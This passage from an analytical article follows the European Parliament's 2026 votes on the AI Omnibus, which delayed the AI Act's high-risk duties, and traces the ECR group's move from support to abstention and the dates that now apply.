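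The EPP wanted to pass the package quickly to end the uncertainty about August. This would have left members less time to examine the permanent changes, which the S&D and the Greens already criticised for lacking an impact assessment. Virkkunen's point about sequence was a better argument for the delay. Keeping the old date would also have given firms certainty, but they would have had to meet the duties without the standards meant to explain them.

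That reply does not cover systems sold during the delay. The Act exempts systems already on the market before a cut-off date. If that date moved with the starting date, hiring software launched in October 2026 would escape duties it would have faced under the old timetable. The exemption would continue after the duties began for newer products in December 2027, so an employer could go on using the software for years without the required checks on its training data.

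A company with a doubtful product would therefore have had a reason to launch it before the deadline, and would have known from the Commission's announcement that it had six months left. It is hard to say how many firms would have done so. Software makers update their products often, and a large enough update would end the exemption, so few could have relied on it indefinitely. But a fixed date would not have removed the incentive to launch early, since any postponement creates it. Lawmakers who wanted both the delay and the protection would have had to narrow the exemption.

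## The Parliament's votes of 2026

Parliament took up the AI omnibus in January 2026, about six months before the first high-risk duties were due to begin. It voted on the bill as a whole four times, twice in committee and twice in plenary. In March nearly every ECR member who took part voted in favour. By mid-June, after negotiators had agreed the final text with the Council, most of the group no longer voted for it.

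### Fixed dates and the committee vote

The rapporteurs' draft report replaced the Commission's floating start date with fixed dates in December 2027 and August 2028, which the Commission had proposed as final deadlines. The European Outdoor Group, a trade association, welcomed the change in *Publication of the IMCO-LIBE draft report and amendments* and noted that the sporting goods federation FESI had taken the same position with the rapporteurs. By 11 March the political groups' negotiators were close to a compromise that kept to the Council's timetable for the high-risk duties, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs finalise their negotiations on report revising AI Act*.

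Members wanted fixed dates for "predictability and legal certainty", according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. These dates gave companies the longest delay the Commission had offered and removed the risk of having to comply at six months' notice. The people whom the duties protect lost the chance of an earlier start, because even if the standards were ready in early 2027, the maker of hiring software would have until December to comply.

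IMCO and LIBE adopted the text on 18 March by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. According to the roll call at the end of the committees' report, eight of the eleven ECR members voted in favour, including Piotr Müller and Assita Kanko. The other three, Stefano Cavedagna, Paolo Inselvini and Daniele Polato, all members of Brothers of Italy, abstained.

In the ECR Group's statement that day, Müller called the vote "a step forward, but only a partial one". He wanted realistic timelines and also wanted lawmakers to remove "obligations that cannot be implemented in practice", but he did not name any.

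Müller was more specific about a rejected ECR committee amendment that would have made the Commission keep clear records of its exchanges with major AI providers. He argued that the Commission was gaining significant powers under the AI Act and needed proper scrutiny. The omnibus did give the Commission's AI Office more to supervise, and a supervisor that deals constantly with a few very large firms can easily come to share their views. The amendment had little to do with simplification, since it would have added a duty, though for the Commission rather than companies. It might have appealed to left-wing members who worried about the influence of American technology firms.

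### The plenary of 26 March

The full Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. According to the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2026), all 74 ECR members who voted were in favour, including the three Italians who had abstained in committee. MLex's *EU lawmakers endorse position on AI Act changes, initiate negotiations* (2026) reported that the plenary had largely confirmed the committees' text and that the first talks with the Council were planned for the same day.

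The ECR had first tabled 14 amendments to the text, according to the European Parliament's *Résultats des votes* (2026). Parliament rejected 13, and the other lapsed. The least popular, with 162 votes for and 406 against, concerned the paragraph of Article 2 that exempts research, testing and development from the Act. The most popular, a new article, received 220 votes. Four of the 14 concerned Articles 111 and 113, which contain the Act's transition periods and starting dates. The results list the articles but not the wording of the amendments, so they don't show whether the group wanted later dates for the high-risk duties or something else, such as a longer exemption for existing systems. Seventy-three ECR members also voted for an amendment by the Patriots to the dates in Article 113, and none voted against it. It failed by 189 votes to 438.

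On one point, Parliament simplified the AI Act less than the Commission had proposed. It voted 444 to 176 to keep the duty to register exempted systems, deleting the Commission's change to the relevant paragraph of Article 6. The ECR's amendment to that paragraph lapsed.

The ECR Group's second statement, *AI Omnibus falls short of delivering real relief for Europe’s innovators*, is undated and refers only to "today's vote". It almost certainly followed the plenary of 26 March, since it was online by 29 April, before the June votes, and the group had already issued a separate statement on the committee vote.

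The ECR called its support this time "necessary but insufficient". It regretted that Parliament had not done more to relieve small and medium-sized firms, and accused the EPP and Renew of talking about competitiveness while voting against measures that would improve it. Müller hoped to change their behaviour, as he thought the ECR had done on migration. That same day, for example, Parliament voted by 389 to 206 to open negotiations on a law about returning migrants who are in the EU illegally. Nearly all EPP members voted with the ECR, the Patriots and Europe of Sovereign Nations, while most Socialists and liberals voted against.

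The EPP did not use that majority for the ECR's amendments on AI, though its votes could have carried any of them. One EPP member and no Renew members voted for the Patriots' amendment to the dates, so the complaint about their voting was accurate in that case. But the EPP had a reason to hold back. Michael McNamara, the rapporteur from Renew, had said after the committee vote that the compromise was acceptable to a majority and "at least the centrist parties". If the EPP had rewritten the compromise with votes from the right, it could have lost the Socialists' support and delayed a bill that had to become law by August.

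### The April talks and the charge against the EPP

Parliament and the Council had agreed on the new dates before their talks of 28 and 29 April. Bracy, in *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*, reports that the talks still failed after twelve hours, at around two in the morning, over AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

Annex I of the AI Act lists those laws in two sections. A product covered by Section A, such as a medical device or a toy, has to satisfy both its own safety law and the AI Act's high-risk duties. Those duties do not apply directly to a product covered by Section B, such as a car or an aircraft. Instead, the EU is supposed to write comparable requirements into that product's own safety law. Parliament wanted to move laws from Section A to Section B, and the Council refused.

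Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, supported looser rules for industrial AI, and Siemens called for an end to "double regulation". Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl of the industry association Digital Europe estimated the unnecessary compliance costs at up to €31 billion. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped lead the negotiations on the original Act, thought the move would split a common framework into "twelve separate compliance logics". A company that makes medical scanners may have to document the same risk twice under two laws. But moving scanners to Section B removes the AI Act's duties immediately, while the duties that replace them depend on later changes to medical law. Until those changes are made, the training data of software that detects tumours may go unchecked.

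If the failure had lasted, the old deadline of 2 August would have stood, though neither institution wanted it. The Greens/EFA's *EPP stalls AI Omnibus negotiations with far right* blamed the EPP and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president, who they said had "found a far right majority" to stall the talks. Kim van Sparrentak, the Greens' negotiator in IMCO, called it "a German EPP coup together with the far right". Her colleague Markéta Gregorová also blamed part of Renew.

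The Greens did not name the ECR, but they almost certainly counted it as part of the majority. According to the group sizes HowTheyVote.eu recorded in June, the EPP, the Patriots and Europe of Sovereign Nations together had 296 of 718 seats and needed the ECR's 81 for a majority. Parliament held no vote that night, so the claim that such a majority had formed rests on the Greens' account. The ECR does not appear to have responded to the claim.

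Arba Kokalari, the EPP's rapporteur, replied that Parliament had voted for "a strong mandate". Both van Sparrentak and Gregorová had voted for it on 26 March, but that does not mean they supported every part of it. The two Greens objected mainly that the EPP was risking the whole bill for one demand. Laura Caroli, a former adviser to Benifei who had worked on the original Act, made a similar criticism without mentioning the far right. She feared that the dispute could cause the omnibus to fail and damage the system for writing standards.

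### The deal of 7 May

The negotiators reached a provisional agreement in the early hours of 7 May. Parliament got only a small part of what it had wanted on products. Machinery would have to comply only with its own safety law, provided that law gave equivalent protection for health and safety. The arrangements for medical devices and toys did not change.

The agreement also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. An AI function that only assists users or improves performance does not automatically trigger the high-risk duties if its failure would not endanger anyone. The agreement extended some of the concessions for small firms to slightly larger ones. The negotiators kept a ban, which Parliament and the Council both wanted, on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

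Member states' ambassadors approved the deal on 13 May, according to Agence Europe's *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package* (2026). On 2 June, IMCO and LIBE endorsed it by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, as Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026) reported. The number of abstentions had nearly doubled since March. Some may have come from the ECR, but the total alone does not show whether they did.

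### Amendments without a vote

The ECR tabled new amendments for the June plenary. Müller signed at least one of them, *Amendement 122*, with Cavedagna and Kosma Złotowski. Pisonero Hernández reports in *European Parliament to vote on Tuesday on simplifying EU rules* that the group wanted Article 2 to specify that the Act does not cover research, testing or development before a system or model goes on the market. The Act already exempted such work, except for tests in real-world conditions. The amendment would therefore have changed little unless it widened the exemption, for example to cover a trial of hiring software on actual applicants.

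The group also wanted to amend Article 6 so that a system would count as high-risk only if it had a genuine safety function. For products, this resembles the narrower definition that the negotiators had already accepted, but for stand-alone systems it would have been a far bigger change. Hiring software, for example, has no safety function in the ordinary sense. The Act treats it as high-risk because it can unfairly deprive people of work, so a strict safety test would have exempted its makers from the duties for high-risk systems.

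Parliament never voted on these amendments, because the plenary votes on the negotiated text first and rival amendments lapse once a majority adopts it. If they had passed, they would have reopened the deal less than seven weeks before the August deadline. There was almost no chance of that, so the amendments mainly put the group's position on record.

The Patriots went further and moved to reject the agreement. Their motion failed by 468 votes to 135, with 51 abstentions, according to Pisonero Hernández in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. If it had succeeded, the high-risk duties would very probably have begun in August under the old rules, the opposite of what the Patriots wanted. In March they had made a more practical proposal, which would have given small and medium-sized firms a simplified way to meet some of the duties on risk management,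 data, documentation and conformity assessment. Parliament rejected it by 427 votes to 206. Even fewer members supported an attached condition that the firm's AI must have been trained on computers inside the EU.

### The abstention of 16 June

Parliament adopted the agreement on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Of the 75 ECR members who voted, 13 were in favour, 62 abstained and none voted against. The other two groups on the right had also supported the bill in March and withdrawn most of their support by June:

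| Group | 26 March (for / against / abstained) | 16 June (for / against / abstained) |
|---|---|---|
| ECR | 74 / 0 / 0 | 13 / 0 / 62 |
| Patriots for Europe | 83 / 0 / 0 | 20 / 6 / 51 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations | 25 / 0 / 2 | 0 / 0 / 22 |

Together the three groups cast 149 fewer votes in favour than in March. The total in favour fell by 146, so the right accounts for the whole decline. Members of other groups were discontented too, especially the French. *AI Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) reported that the French members of Renew and the Socialists largely abstained.

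The national totals allow a partial breakdown of the ECR's vote by party. All 21 Swedish members voted and none abstained. Since nobody in the ECR voted against, the three Sweden Democrats must have voted in favour. The group's other ten votes in favour could have come from any of the remaining parties. Brothers of Italy and Law and Justice, the group's two largest parties, had 44 seats between them. Even if all ten of those votes and all six of the group's absences came from these two parties, at least 28 of their members, a majority, abstained.

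Müller had announced in the debate the day before that the group would abstain because the regulation did not go far enough in simplifying the rules and supporting the development of AI. The group gave a longer explanation in a third statement, *Nudifier ban adopted, but AI Omnibus falls short on simplification*. It acknowledged that some elements moved in the right direction, but it considered the package too cautious and its relief for companies limited, and feared that the package would concentrate more power in the Commission.

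The ECR had already raised these objections in March, when it complained about weak simplification and the Commission's growing powers but voted unanimously in favour. One difference is that the March vote only opened negotiations, so members could support the text and still hope to improve it, which was no longer possible by June. Parliament had also given up most of its demand on products, the largest piece of deregulation in its position. This probably made the deal less attractive to the ECR, although Müller's reported explanation was more general.

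The abstention did not endanger the delay, since the bill would have passed by 423 votes to 119 even if all 62 abstaining members had voted against it. By abstaining, they could let the new dates through without taking responsibility for the rest of the package. The Greens had the opposite complaint, that there had been no need to reopen the Act. They and The Left said the EU had "yielded to blackmail". Even so, 35 of the 46 Greens who voted supported the agreement, which included the ban on sexual deepfakes they had fought for.

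### The law in force

Parliament and the Council completed the law on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS. This was six days before the old August deadline. By then, providers had either spent money preparing for a deadline that no longer applied or taken a considerable legal risk by waiting.

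The main dates are now these:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the rest of the Act, including most duties of openness |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on sexual deepfakes and AI-generated child abuse material; machine-readable labels on AI-generated content from systems already on the market before August |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for product-embedded high-risk systems |

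August 2026 therefore remained an important deadline for many firms, as the Portuguese law firm Morais Leitão warned its clients in *European Parliament approves Digital Omnibus package on AI* (2026). Chatbot makers got no general pause.

Observers outside the political groups agree that the law delayed the AI Act more than it changed it. *Plenary round-up* (Fergurson and Sochacka, 2026), written for Parliament's research service, found that the law left the Act's "core provisions and risk-based approach" alone. *Digital Omnibus On AI* (De Smedt, 2026), a lawyer's assessment of the May deal, similarly described longer timelines and targeted changes within the same basic structure. McNamara considered this an achievement because he had wanted to extend the deadlines while preserving the Act. Kokalari told entrepreneurs that Parliament was "pressing the pause button" and also cutting red tape.

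How much red tape the changes cut depends on the product. Manufacturers of industrial machines avoid a second set of requirements, and makers of devices with a harmless AI feature may avoid the high-risk duties. Providers of hiring software get sixteen more months, but must then meet nearly all of the original Act's requirements. If those duties were unworkable in 2026, as Müller suggested of some obligations, most of them will still be unworkable in December 2027. The extra time may be enough if firms mainly lacked standards, provided the standards arrive.
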